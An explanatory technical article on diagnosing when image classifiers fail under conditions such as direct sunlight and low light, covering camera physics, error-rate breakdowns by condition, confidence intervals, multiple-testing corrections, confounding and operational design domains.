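# Finding the conditions in which an image classifier fails

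## Why can an accurate classifier fail in sunlight or darkness?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "stop sign", "pedestrian" or "empty road". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Developers give the network a training set, which is a large collection of images labelled with their correct classes, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers largely match the labels. They then run the network on a test set, a collection of labelled images that they kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly, and the error rate is the share it labels incorrectly, so 95% accuracy means a 5% error rate.

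A classifier's accuracy is an average over the images in its test set. Suppose the sun shines into the lens in 3% of those images, and the classifier gets a quarter of them wrong. These errors add 0.03 × 25% = 0.75 percentage points to the overall error rate. If the error rate on the other 97% of images is 4%, the overall error rate is 4.63%, so the classifier is still more than 95% accurate on the test set. But if the same classifier is used with a west-facing camera that looks into low sun for a third of its working hours, its error rate rises to 11%.

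A condition is a describable circumstance of the scene or the camera, such as direct sunlight, fog or very low brightness. The baseline condition is the ordinary one against which testers compare the others, often clear daylight. A slice is a set of test images that share a condition or some other attribute. A failure case is an image that the classifier labels wrongly, and a robust case is one that it labels correctly. Small slices are hard to compare because an error rate from, for example, forty images is very uncertain.

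Test sets often contain few images from difficult conditions. Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that developers almost always draw the test set at random from the same collection as the training set. If that collection has hardly any night scenes, the test set has hardly any either, and the accuracy figure gives no information about performance at night. A difference between the training images and the images a classifier meets in use is called distribution shift. Robustness to natural conditions, such as fog and low sun, differs from robustness to deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for whatever change fools a particular classifier and adapts to its defences.

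### From the scene to the pixels

Ceccarelli and Secci, in *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, describe the parts of a camera in the order in which light and signal pass through them. The lens focuses light on the image sensor, a silicon chip with millions of receivers. Each receiver builds up an electrical charge proportional to the number of photons that hit it, and a converter turns the charge into a number. The receivers do not distinguish colours, so a mosaic of red, green and blue filters covers them, and an image processor estimates each pixel's two missing colours from its neighbours. The processor also reduces noise, corrects lens errors and compresses the file. In the usual format, each pixel has three numbers between 0 and 255.

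Three settings control the exposure. Aperture is the size of the lens opening, which photographers write as an f-number. The light reaching the sensor falls with the square of that number, so f/10 admits a quarter of the light of f/5. A wide aperture brightens the picture but leaves less of the scene in focus. Shutter speed is how long the sensor collects light, and a long exposure blurs anything that moves. ISO is the sensitivity setting. Raising it brightens the picture without admitting more light, so it also makes noise more visible.

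Most cameras set all three automatically, using a function called auto exposure. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) note in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* that auto exposure aims for pictures that look good to people, which may not be the pictures a classifier handles best. Tests with a real camera under controlled light can show whether the two differ. They also note that the signal from the sensor limits what any later processing can achieve.

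### What direct sunlight does

Each sensor pixel can hold only so much charge, and the values in the image stop at 255, so everything brighter than the limit is recorded as 255. If a pale sign and its white lettering both exceed the limit, the lettering disappears from the image. Software cannot recover it from this clipped highlight, because many different scenes would have produced the same block of 255s.

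Sunlight can also cause lens flare. *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal* (2020) explains that every real lens scatters and reflects a small fraction of the incoming light along unintended paths. This stray light is usually too faint to notice, but the sun is many orders of magnitude brighter than the rest of the scene, so even a small fraction of its light leaves visible marks elsewhere in the picture. Reflections inside the lens produce spots and rings, known as ghosts. These can form in many ways, because a lens with *n* glass elements has 2*n* surfaces and light that bounces twice can do so at any pair of them. That gives *n*(2*n* − 1) combinations, or 45 for a five-element lens.

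Scattered light spreads a haze over part or all of the picture. *Automatic Flare Spot Artifact Detection and Removal in Photographs* (2021) calls this veiling glare, and it can reduce contrast drastically. Suppose two neighbouring patches have brightness 200 and 100. Their contrast, the difference divided by the sum, is 33%. If stray light adds 600 units to both, they become 800 and 700, and their contrast falls below 7%. The patches still differ by 100 units, so veiling glare need not destroy information as clipping does, but the stray light also adds noise and pushes pixels closer to clipping.

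The severity of flare depends on the camera and the angle of the light as well as the weather. *Toward Flare-Free Images* (2023) lists the angle at which the light enters, the number and arrangement of lens elements and the shape of the aperture blades. Dust, scratches and grease also scatter light, according to *Toward Real Flare Removal* (2023), and a protective glass in front of the lens adds reflections. A test that finds a classifier weak in direct sun therefore also reflects the particular camera used and how clean it was.

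Baek and colleagues observe that strong light from above also alters an object's appearance by casting strong shadows. A hard shadow edge across a traffic sign can resemble part of its design. The difference in brightness between the object's lit and shaded sides may also exceed the range the sensor can record in one exposure. When the sun is behind the object, auto exposure tends to reduce the exposure for the whole frame, which leaves the object as a dark silhouette.

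Few studies have measured these effects directly on classifiers. Ceccarelli and Secci added flare to road photographs and tested object detectors, programs that locate objects as well as naming them. Average precision, a summary score for detection, fell from 87% to 60% for the least affected of four single-camera detectors and from 89% to 57% for the most affected. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave two small vision-language models (models that relate images to text) 100 food photographs with four possible labels for each. Tripling the brightness to imitate glare lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen2-VL, from 99% to 87%. This change reproduces clipping but not stray light, ghosts or shadows, so the modest loss is weak evidence that the model would stay accurate with real sun in the lens.

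### What very low light does

Photons arrive at random, so even a perfect sensor has some noise, called shot noise. If a pixel receives *N* photons on average, the count varies from one exposure to the next by about √*N*, so the relative uncertainty is 1/√*N*. With 10,000 photons that is 1%, which is hardly visible. With 100 photons it is 10%, and with four it is 50%, at which point a grey patch is hard to tell from another that is half as bright.

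*DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) models further errors from real sensors, namely noise from the readout electronics, stripes along the rows of the sensor, and rounding when the converter turns charge into whole numbers. Its formulas also show how darkness compresses the range of pixel values. Photographers measure exposure in steps of a factor of two, so a drop of *k* steps multiplies the light by 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. The usual image format stores roughly the 2.2th root of the light, so a nine-step drop (1/512 of the light) lowers a pixel from 255 to about 15 and leaves about 16 levels for shades that previously had 256.

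Changing the camera settings only partly helps in the dark. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs moving objects, a higher ISO brightens the noise along with the signal, and many small cameras cannot open their aperture any wider. Glare is also worse in dark scenes. By day, the surroundings are bright enough to hide the glow around a lamp, but at night, as *Flare7K* (2022) explains, the glow is much brighter than the scene behind it.

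Reports of "low light" often confuse a dark scene with a dark image. In the set-up of *E-VLA* (2026), a study of robots working in dim rooms, most pixels fell below 20 on the 0–255 scale once the illumination dropped under 75 lux. *E-VLA* also notes that image brightness depends on the sensor and its processing. Another camera could therefore produce a readable image at 75 lux.

Accuracy can stay high as images get darker and then fall sharply. Ferdous reduced the brightness of the food photographs and added noise. At 30% of the original brightness, Qwen2-VL still labelled 92% correctly, but at 15% it labelled only 22% correctly, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The second model, SmolVLM, dropped from 97% to 42%. Qwen2-VL's reported confidence stayed at about 87%, so a user monitoring it would have had no warning. The exact figures are imprecise because each setting had only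 100 photographs, but sampling error does not explain a fall of that size.

Park and colleagues separated the effects of darkness and noise by making two versions of each indoor scene, one darker and one both darker and with sensor noise. They asked vision-language models multiple-choice questions about the rooms, a task similar to classification. Accuracy fell in both versions, and fell further with noise. In the darkest noisy images, one model answered "black" to 88% of the questions about colour, although black was the correct answer to 15%.

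### Lost information and missing training experience

A classifier can fail on a dark or glaring picture because the picture lacks the information needed to recognise the object, or because the information is there but the classifier was trained on few pictures like it. The error rate alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Let *e*(*c*) be a classifier's error rate in condition *c*, and let *e*\*(*c*) be the lowest error rate that any method could reach on images taken in that condition. Lost information accounts for *e*\*(*c*), and the classifier accounts for the rest, *e*(*c*) − *e*\*(*c*). The usual suspected cause of the classifier's part is a lack of training on such images, but there are other possible causes. Lohn darkened and brightened 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and tested five networks that had all been trained on unaltered ImageNet images.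 Two of them (VGG-16 and VGG-19) were fairly stable and another (InceptionV3) did poorly, so network design and training method evidently matter too.

Nobody can measure *e*\* directly, but any classifier that does well on the images gives an upper bound on it. Processing an image afterwards cannot lower *e*\*, because no computation on an image can increase the information it carries about the true class, a result called the data processing inequality. Ma, Laydevant and colleagues (2026) isolated the loss of information in *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* by simulating images from FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, at ever lower photon counts with shot noise as the only defect. The information about the class fell rapidly below 10,000 to 100,000 photons per frame, or about 13 to 130 photons per pixel for these 28 by 28 pixel images.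 A network's accuracy fell with it even though the network had trained on the noisy frames, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the decline.

Some errors at night come from a lack of night images in training rather than from information lost in the dark. In *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, Mishra and Lone (2025) tested three classifiers on eight kinds of Indian traffic sign at night. Trained only on daytime images, the classifiers reached 72%, 72% and 84% accuracy. Adding an equal number of night images raised accuracy to 93%, 94% and 89%. With night images alone, the best classifier reached 97%, so lost information can account for only about 3 points of error on these pictures.

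Two features of the study inflate that figure. The researchers discarded every frame in which glare or blur left no sign discernible, which removed the worst cases of lost information before the test. The same physical sign can also appear in several images, so some signs in the test may also have been in the training images. Even so, the gap between training only on day images and training that included night images is too large for either feature to explain. *WebSerial Vision Training for Microcontrollers* (2026) similarly reports, from a small experiment with microcontroller cameras, that classifiers worked reliably in dim light when their training images were taken in that same light.

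Brightening a dark image adds no information, so if it improves accuracy, the classifier was failing to use information already in the image. *SynDORBench* (2026) found that large vision-language models did far worse at night than by day, and that artificial brightening recovered a modest part of the loss. *Enabling Image Recognition on Constrained Devices Using Neural Network Pruning* (2020) describes a small classifier used to monitor an underpass. It classified every empty scene correctly by day but none at night, when it labelled 97% of them as pedestrians. Converting the night images into day-like ones raised its accuracy on cyclists from 35% to 75% but lowered its accuracy on pedestrians from 80% to 65%. Some of the original 80% was probably luck, given how readily the classifier labelled night images as pedestrians.

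Inspecting the failure cases by eye is not very reliable, because a picture that looks black to a person can hold small differences between pixels that a program can use. In a test of open-ended questions about darkened rooms, Park and colleagues found that people's scores fell from 85% to 51%, while the scores of GPT-4o, a large vision-language model, fell only from 75% to 67%. Some of the model's answers may have been good guesses about what rooms usually contain.

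Lost information and missing training examples call for different remedies. More training images from the weak condition can help a classifier trained on few of them, but they cannot restore a number on a sign that was lost to clipping. That requires a change before or during capture, such as a lamp, a clean or shaded lens, a different exposure or another kind of sensor. If no such change is possible, the system can decline to answer. Ma and colleagues showed how much capture can matter in an extreme case. They lit each FashionMNIST picture with a few specially computed patterns instead of uniform light, and classified 73% of the pictures correctly from an average of 4.9 detected photons per picture.

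## How are errors broken down by condition and compared with the robust cases?

An error breakdown needs three facts about every test image: its correct class, the class the classifier gave it, and its condition. Testers can then pick a condition and compare the classifier's error rate in it with the baseline. They can also calculate how much more common the condition is among the failure cases than among the robust cases.

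An invented test set of 10,000 road scenes shows how both comparisons work. Each image belongs to one of four conditions, and the classifier misclassifies 450 of them, an overall error rate of 4.5%.

### Error rates against the baseline

Two figures compare the error rate in a condition, *e*(*c*), with the baseline:

error ratio = *e*(*c*) / *e*(baseline)

excess errors = errors in *c* − (images in *c*) × *e*(baseline)

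A condition's excess errors are the errors that would disappear if the classifier were as accurate in that condition as it is in clear daylight. Direct sunlight has 90 − 500 × 3% = 75 excess errors.

| Condition | Images | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval | Error ratio | Excess errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight (baseline) | 8,000 | 240 | 3.0% | 2.6–3.4% | 1 | 0 |
| Overcast | 1,200 | 45 | 3.75% | 2.8–5.0% | 1.25 | 9 |
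| Direct sunlight | 500 | 90 | 18% | 14.9–21.6% | 6.0 | 75 |
| Very low brightness | 300 | 75 | 25% | 20.4–30.2% | 8.3 | 66 |

The classifier's error rate is highest in the dark, but direct sunlight causes more excess errors because it appears in more images. A team that wants to reduce the total number of errors would start with sunlight, unless errors in the dark are more dangerous or easier to fix. If a camera took 10% of its images in the dark rather than 3%, darkness would cause more excess errors than sunlight, at 22% × 1,000 = 220 per 10,000 images.

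An error ratio means little unless the tester names the reference group. The ratio for overcast images is 0.83 when the reference is the whole test set, which has a 4.5% error rate. Overcast therefore looks easier than average, even though it is slightly harder than clear daylight. The overall error rate also depends on how the classifier performs in other conditions. If an improved classifier made no errors in the dark, the overall rate would fall to 3.75% and the overcast ratio would rise to 1.0, even though the error rate on overcast images had not changed.

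### Failure cases against robust cases

In the example, clear daylight images make up 53% of the failure cases (240 of 450) but 81% of the robust cases, so they are less common among the failures than among the successes. Someone who looked only at the failures might miss this and conclude that daylight was the main problem.

The odds ratio expresses this comparison in one number. The odds of a condition are the number of images that have it divided by the number that do not. Among the failure cases, 90 images have direct sunlight and 360 do not, so the odds of sunlight are 90/360 = 0.25. Among the 9,550 robust cases, the odds are 410/9,140 = 0.045. The odds ratio is therefore 0.25/0.045, or about 5.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that sunlight was equally common in both groups.

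| Condition | Share of failure cases | Share of robust cases | Odds ratio against all other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 53.3% | 81.3% | 0.26 |
| Overcast | 10.0% | 12.1% | 0.81 |
| Direct sunlight | 20.0% | 4.3% | 5.6 |
| Very low brightness | 16.7% | 2.4% | 8.3 |

Bayes' rule links the two comparisons. It relates the probability of an error in a given condition to the probability of the condition among the errors:

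P(error | *c*) = P(*c* | error) × P(error) / P(*c*)

Dividing both sides by P(error) gives:

P(error | *c*) / P(error) = P(*c* | error) / P(*c*)

For sunlight the left side is 18% / 4.5% = 4, and the right side is 20% / 5% = 4. This is the error ratio with the whole test set as its reference group, the version that Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, use. The same rule in terms of odds is:

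odds of error in *c* = overall odds of error × P(*c* | error) / P(*c* | correct)

For sunlight this gives (450/9,550) × (20% / 4.3%) = 0.22, which equals 90/410. Dividing this equation by the same one for all images without sunlight cancels the overall odds of error. The odds ratio is therefore the same whether the tester starts from the conditions or from the failures, and it does not depend on how many robust cases the sample contains.

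This property saves work when someone has to record the condition of each image by hand. Suppose a tester examines all 450 failure cases but only 450 randomly chosen robust cases. About 19 of the robust cases will have direct sunlight, which gives an odds ratio of (90/360) / (19/431) = 5.7, close to the value from all 10,000 images. The tester can't read the error rate for sunlit images directly from this sample, where 90 of the 109 sunlit images are failures, but can use Bayes' rule and the overall error rate, if it is known, to recover the correct figure of about 18%. The smaller sample also gives a less precise odds ratio, with a 95% interval of 3.4 to 9.5, compared with 4.3 to 7.2 for the full set.

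In the example, the error rate without direct sunlight is 360/9,500 = 3.8%, so errors are 4.75 times as frequent in direct sunlight. Readers often take the odds ratio of 5.6 to mean that they are 5.6 times as frequent. The two figures nearly agree only when errors are rare in both groups. The error rate is easier to understand, so a report that gives an odds ratio should also give the error rate wherever the data allow it.

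Failure cases can also differ from robust cases because some classes are harder than others. If a classifier struggles with bicycles, and bicycles often appear near trees, trees will be common among the failures even if they don't cause the errors. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, avoid this by comparing failure cases with correctly classified images of the same class. In one test, they deliberately trained a chest X-ray classifier to associate tubes and other devices with the absence of a collapsed lung. Words such as "tube" and "line" then stood out in the text accompanying the misclassified images.

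### How much can chance explain?

Another 500 sunlit images would give a slightly different error rate, so every rate in the table is an estimate. A 95% confidence interval puts a range around it, using a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. For an observed rate *p* in *n* images, with *z* = 1.96, Wilson's interval is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

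The confidence interval for the error rate in direct sunlight runs from 14.9% to 21.6%, far above the daylight rate. A slice with three errors in 20 images has an observed error rate of 15%, but its interval runs from 5% to 36%. Its true error rate could be almost as low as in daylight or twice as high as in direct sunlight.

The simpler textbook formula, the Wald interval, is *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), but it is unreliable in small slices. For three errors in 20 images, its lower limit is below zero. For no errors in 20, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while Wilson's upper limit is 16%. In simulations reported by *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time in groups of 10 and 95.6% of the time in groups of 200. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust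 the Results* (2026), which concerns tests of language models, found that Wilson's interval and the similar Jeffreys interval performed best on simulated yes-or-no results. This finding should carry over to image classifiers, because their answers are also either right or wrong.

The width of an interval typically shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so halving it for sunlit images would take 2,000 of them instead of 500. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared interval methods on 24 medical imaging tasks, with 19 trained models for each type of task. The number of cases needed for a reliable interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the measure of performance and the method. Scores that weight every class equally needed more cases than scores that weight every image equally.

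These formulas assume that the images are independent, but frames from the same video are not. Suppose the 500 sunlit images come from 50 drives with ten frames each, and errors within a drive have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the estimated error rate is then 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large, so the 500 frames carry about as much information as 91 independent images, and the interval widens to roughly 11 to 27%. A tester can avoid estimating the correlation by repeatedly drawing whole drives at random, with replacement, and recalculating the error rate each time.

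Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is larger than chance would usually produce. In the table, the intervals for sunlight and darkness overlap, because the first ends at 21.6% and the second begins at 20.4%. But a direct test of the 7-point difference gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if the true rates were equal.

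A large p-value does not show that a condition is robust. The test for overcast against daylight gives a p-value of 0.16, which could mean either that there is no difference or that there are too few images to detect one. The interval for the difference is more useful. It runs from overcast being 0.4 points better than daylight to 1.9 points worse, so a team that had decided beforehand to tolerate a 2-point drop could call overcast robust.

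Before testing, a team can calculate the power of a comparison, which is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size. A slice needs about 340 images to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 3% to 6%. With 20 images, the chance is about 11%. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), which evaluates software for approving medical treatment in advance, treats a comparison with less than 80% power as inconclusive. Testers of image classifiers could sensibly do the same, because otherwise the rarest conditions would appear robust just because they have too little data.

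### Many slices produce false alarms

Ten conditions and 20 object classes make 200 slices. If the classifier does equally well on all of them, comparing each slice with the rest of the test set at the 5% significance level will still give about ten false alarms. In small slices, chance alone can produce large differences. If each slice has 20 images and a true error rate of 4.5%, the chance of three or more errors in a slice is about 5.9%, so roughly 12 of the 200 slices will have an observed error rate of 15% or more. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which describes a program that searches for slices with high error rates, also warns about small samples.

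The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.05/200 = 0.00025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real weaknesses. Holm's version gives the same guarantee and detects at least as many. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/200, the next with 0.05/199 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

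The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the slices it flags. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest rank *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most (*k*/200) × 0.05, and flags the first *k* slices. If ten slices have p-values below 0.0025 but only four of them are below 0.00025, Bonferroni flags four and Benjamini–Hochberg flags at least ten. It suits a first search, when a false alarm only leads to some extra checking. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied Bonferroni when testing whether a chest X-ray classifier performed differently on particular groups, and Benjamini–Hochberg when screening many attributes to describe those groups.

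The number of tests also depends on the comparisons. Testing every pair among 200 slices takes 19,900 tests, while testing each slice against other images takes 200. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) take the second approach in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, and apply Holm's correction. They warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. If a tester notices seven errors among the sunlit pictures of delivery vans and then tests only that slice, the correction should still count the other slices, because the tester has in effect searched through them first.

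Sorting slices by p-value is also a poor way to find the worst ones, because large slices reach small p-values more easily. *FreaAI* (2021), which describes a slice-finding program, gives an example from census records in which a slice of 122 records had an accuracy of 68.8% and a slice of 8,538 had 79.7%, yet the larger slice had a much lower p-value. *FreaAI* regards this as an advantage, since small slices are more often artefacts. That is reasonable for a general search, but a rare condition such as low sun can be dangerous even if its slice is always small. Analysts should use the p-value to judge whether a difference is believable, and the error rate and excess errors to judge how much it matters.

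The best check is to test the slices again on new images. If ten of the 200 slices are false alarms, a second test at the 5% level will flag about 0.5 of them on average. New images also give a less exaggerated error rate. A slice that stood out in a search probably did so partly by chance, so its error rate in the original test set tends to be too high. Bissoto and colleagues formed their groups on 22,263 X-rays and measured performance on another 22,281. In 11 of the 15 groups, their classifier's accuracy differed significantly from its accuracy on the remaining images. Randomly splitting one collection protects against chance findings, but it does not show that a weakness will recur with another camera or in another city.

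### Is darkness the cause, or small objects?

Besides chance, the difference could come from a confounder, which is another factor that varies with the condition and also affects errors. Bissoto and colleagues note that chest X-ray classifiers perform differently on men and women, but that the difference often comes from tubes and other support devices rather than from sex. In the road scenes, the night-time photographs may show more distant objects, which look small in the image. The counts by size are as follows.

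| Object size | Dark images | Errors in the dark | Daylight images | Errors in daylight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 68 (34%) | 1,000 | 120 (12%) |
| Larger | 100 | 7 (7%) | 7,000 | 120 (1.7%) |

Small objects are harder in both conditions, and they make up two-thirds of the dark images but only one-eighth of the daylight images. Standardisation removes this difference by giving both conditions the same mix of sizes. With the daylight mix, the error rate in the dark is:

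12.5% × 34% + 87.5% × 7% = 10.4%

The daylight error rate remains 3%, but the gap has shrunk from 22 percentage points to about 7, and the error ratio has fallen from 8.3 to 3.5. Darkness still matters, but it explains only part of the original gap.

This result depends heavily on the seven errors among 100 larger objects, because the calculation gives those images 87.5% of the weight. An approximate 95% interval for the standardised rate is 6% to 15%. The whole interval is above the daylight rate, but the size of the effect is uncertain. More photographs of larger objects in the dark would narrow the interval most effectively.

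The result also depends on which mix of sizes the tester chooses. If the daylight images had the same mix of sizes as the dark images, their error rate would be (2/3) × 12% + (1/3) × 1.7% = 8.6%. Of the crude 22-point gap, 5.6 points would then come from the difference in sizes and 16.4 points from higher error rates at the same size.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a general formula for this split, with one term for the change in the mix of cases and one for the change in error on the same kind of case. With the daylight mix, by contrast, higher error rates at the same size account for only 7.4 points. Both calculations are correct. The daylight mix shows how much the error would rise if the usual daytime scenes became dark, and the dark mix shows how much it would fall if the present night scenes were lit.

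Odds ratios allow a similar adjustment. The crude odds ratio for darkness against daylight is 10.8, but the ratio is 3.8 for small objects and 4.3 for larger ones. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the ratios from the size groups into a weighted average, here 3.8. With many factors the groups become too small for this, so analysts usually use logistic regression, which models the odds of an error from all the factors together. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* combines such a model with standardisation to compare error rates between groups with different kinds of cases.

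Another method gives each image a weight. The analyst estimates the probability *q* that an image with certain features is dark rather than daylit, then weights dark images by 1/*q* and daylight images by 1/(1 − *q*). Only 100 of the 7,100 images of larger objects are dark, so each of those 100 gets a weight of 71, and one extra error among them would raise the estimated dark error rate by almost a percentage point. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026), which concerns classifiers that return sets of possible labels, describes this instability and an alternative. Weighting dark images by 1 − *q* and daylight images by *q* emphasises the kinds of image that both groups contain. In the example, these weights give error rates of 24.0% in the dark and 8.2% in daylight. These estimates are more stable, but they describe a mix of scenes closer to the night-time mix.

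Weighting cannot help where the conditions do not overlap. If every dark image showed a small object, the data would contain no information about larger objects in the dark. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore directly compares only the kinds of case that occur in both groups and accounts for the others separately.

Adjusting for the wrong factor can hide a real effect. Darkness lowers contrast, and low contrast causes errors, so comparing dark and daylight images of equal contrast would miss some of the errors that darkness causes. Object size is a suitable factor to adjust for because darkness does not make an object smaller, but motion blur is unsuitable if the camera lengthened its exposure because the scene was dark. Testers should choose the factors based on what they know about the scene and the camera, before they see how each choice changes the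 result.

The mix of classes in each group matters as much as the group's size. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two situations that can produce unequal error rates. In label shift, the groups contain different shares of each class, but images of a given class look alike in both groups. A classifier that sees only the image then has the same error rate on a given class in both groups. In presentation shift, images of the same class look different from one group to the other, so error rates can differ even within a class. Glare and darkness change how objects look, so their effect should remain when testers compare error rates on stop signs alone.

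Sutariya and Petersen found a probable case of label shift in photographs of skin lesions. Accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, apparently because the groups had different proportions of malignant lesions. The groups did not differ significantly in the probability that the classifier scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, a measure that does not depend on those proportions.

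Standardisation cannot correct for the removal of difficult images from a test set. Pfohl and colleagues show that biased selection can invalidate both simple and adjusted comparisons unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked. For example, Mishra and Lone discarded illegible night frames, and we cannot tell from the remaining frames how much this lowered the measured error rate.

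### The same object in two conditions

Testers can avoid much of this adjustment by photographing the same object from the same position in both conditions. Size, class, distance and background then stay the same, including features that nobody thought to record. Suppose a team photographs 300 objects once in daylight and once in the dark:

| | Correct in the dark | Wrong in the dark |
|---|---|---|
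| Correct in daylight | 255 | 33 |
| Wrong in daylight | 6 | 6 |

The error rate is 4% in daylight and 13% in the dark. Of the 300 objects, the classifier got 33 right only in daylight and 6 right only in the dark, which accounts for the entire difference of 9 points, since (33 − 6)/300 = 9%. If darkness made no difference, those 39 objects should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split: (33 − 6)²/39 = 18.7, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00002. The odds ratio for matched pairs is 33/6 = 5.5.

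Matching controls only for what stays the same between the photographs. A night-time picture may also have a wet road, lit shop windows or a longer exposure, and the effects of those differences can't be separated from the effect of darkness. The pairs also include only objects that someone could photograph twice, so parked cars are easier to include than moving pedestrians. Causal audits can instead create pairs by editing the light in a single photograph, provided the edit changes nothing else.

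### Conditions that combine

Two conditions interact when their joint effect differs from what one would expect from their separate effects. Suppose the road scenes also record whether the road was wet. In clear daylight the classifier errs on 200 of 7,200 dry scenes (2.8%) and 40 of 800 wet ones (5%). In direct sunlight it errs on 52 of 400 dry scenes (13%) and 38 of 100 wet ones (38%). If the effects added, the error rate for sun on a wet road would be about 15%. If they multiplied, it would be about 23%. The observed 38% is higher than both, as is the lower end of its interval, 29%. Sunlight reflecting off the wet surface is a plausible reason.

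Whether two conditions interact, and in which direction, can depend on whether the change in error rate is measured as a difference or a ratio. Darkness adds 22 percentage points to the error rate for small objects and 5 for larger ones, but it multiplies the rate by 2.8 for small objects and by 4.1 for larger ones. It therefore harms the recognition of small objects more by the first measure but less by the second. A team counting errors will care most about the difference in percentage points, and should state that it used this measure when it reports an interaction.

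Many combinations of conditions also have hardly any images, since ten conditions that can occur together form 45 pairs and 120 triples. Sutariya and Petersen let the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. Knowledge of cameras and light can further narrow the list to combinations worth checking, such as low sun and wet roads.

*Automated Evaluation of Semantic Segmentation Robustness for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Berrio and colleagues, 2018), an early study of road scenes, found an interaction between shadow and place. It tested semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel rather than to the whole image. The team drove the same route around the University of Sydney each week for six months. They used a lidar, a laser scanner that shadows barely affect, to locate points on the road surface, then calculated what share of those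 points a network called ENet had also labelled as road.

On a drive with almost no shadows, many images scored above 98%. On a drive with moderate shadows, the scores shifted down towards 96%. On a drive with strong shadows, they formed two peaks, a larger one above 95% and a smaller one around 84%. The lower scores came mainly from particular places in partial shade, such as under trees. An average for "strong shadow" would have fallen between the peaks, where few images scored. "Partial shade under trees" is a more useful condition for a tester than "strong shadow", because it identifies where the network fails and what to photograph next.

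The evidence for the cause is limited. The images for each level of shadow came from a single drive, consecutive frames resemble one another, and the researchers had adapted the network to the campus using about 200 images, mostly from cloudy days. Unfamiliar places could therefore account for part of the effect. The score also does not penalize false detections, so a network that labelled every pixel as road would have scored 100%.

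## How is the condition of each image established?

Every image in the invented test set of road scenes was already labeled with a condition. Real photographs rarely have such labels, so testers have to choose a list of conditions and decide which apply to each image. If the classifier fails in a condition that isn't on the list, the breakdown will not show that weakness. Wrong labels usually make a real weakness look smaller than it is.

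### Drawing up the list

A natural starting point is the operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which a system should work. The idea and the best-known lists of conditions come from automated driving. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), international standard 34503, specifies how to describe an automated vehicle's domain. The draft that ISO circulated in 2022 groups the attributes into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (the traffic and the vehicle itself). Its environmental conditions are air temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, particulates, illumination and connectivity.

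The standard drew on PAS 1883, a specification that BSI, the British standards body, first published as *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). BSI withdrew that version in March 2025. The current version, BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025), explains how to apply the international standard and leaves out the parts that the standard replaced.

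Testers of an image classifier need to adapt such a list, because connectivity doesn't affect a photograph but the state of the camera affects it a great deal. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) includes brightness, contrast and blur among the parameters for optical sensors on aircraft. It also has a group of parameters for the health of the system, such as wear and sensor faults, where a dirty lens would fit. Each parameter has a range of permitted values, which testers can use to find hard cases. Edge cases have one parameter at its limit, such as the sun at its lowest permitted height. In the corner cases of the paper's worked example, two parameters are at their limits together.

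Kaakai and colleagues also describe a sign that the list of parameters is incomplete. They call data "novelty" if they lie inside every stated limit but would lie outside if the list had one more parameter. Suppose a classifier fails on a group of pictures with ordinary brightness, no rain and a high sun, and all of them were taken with frost on the lens. The team should then add frost to the list and decide whether the system has to work with it.

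Lists of weather and light still leave out much of what surrounds an object. Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2024), in *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained*, propose seven "granularity orders" for describing a road scene, from surface detail up to the type of region. Applied to a stop sign, they would look like this:

| Order | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | Domain | City |
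| +2 | Scene | Shopping street |
| +1 | Group of similar objects | Traffic signs |
| 0 | The object itself | Stop sign |
| −1 | The side in view | Front |
| −2 | Component | Red face of the sign |
| −3 | Surface detail | Lettering, reflections |

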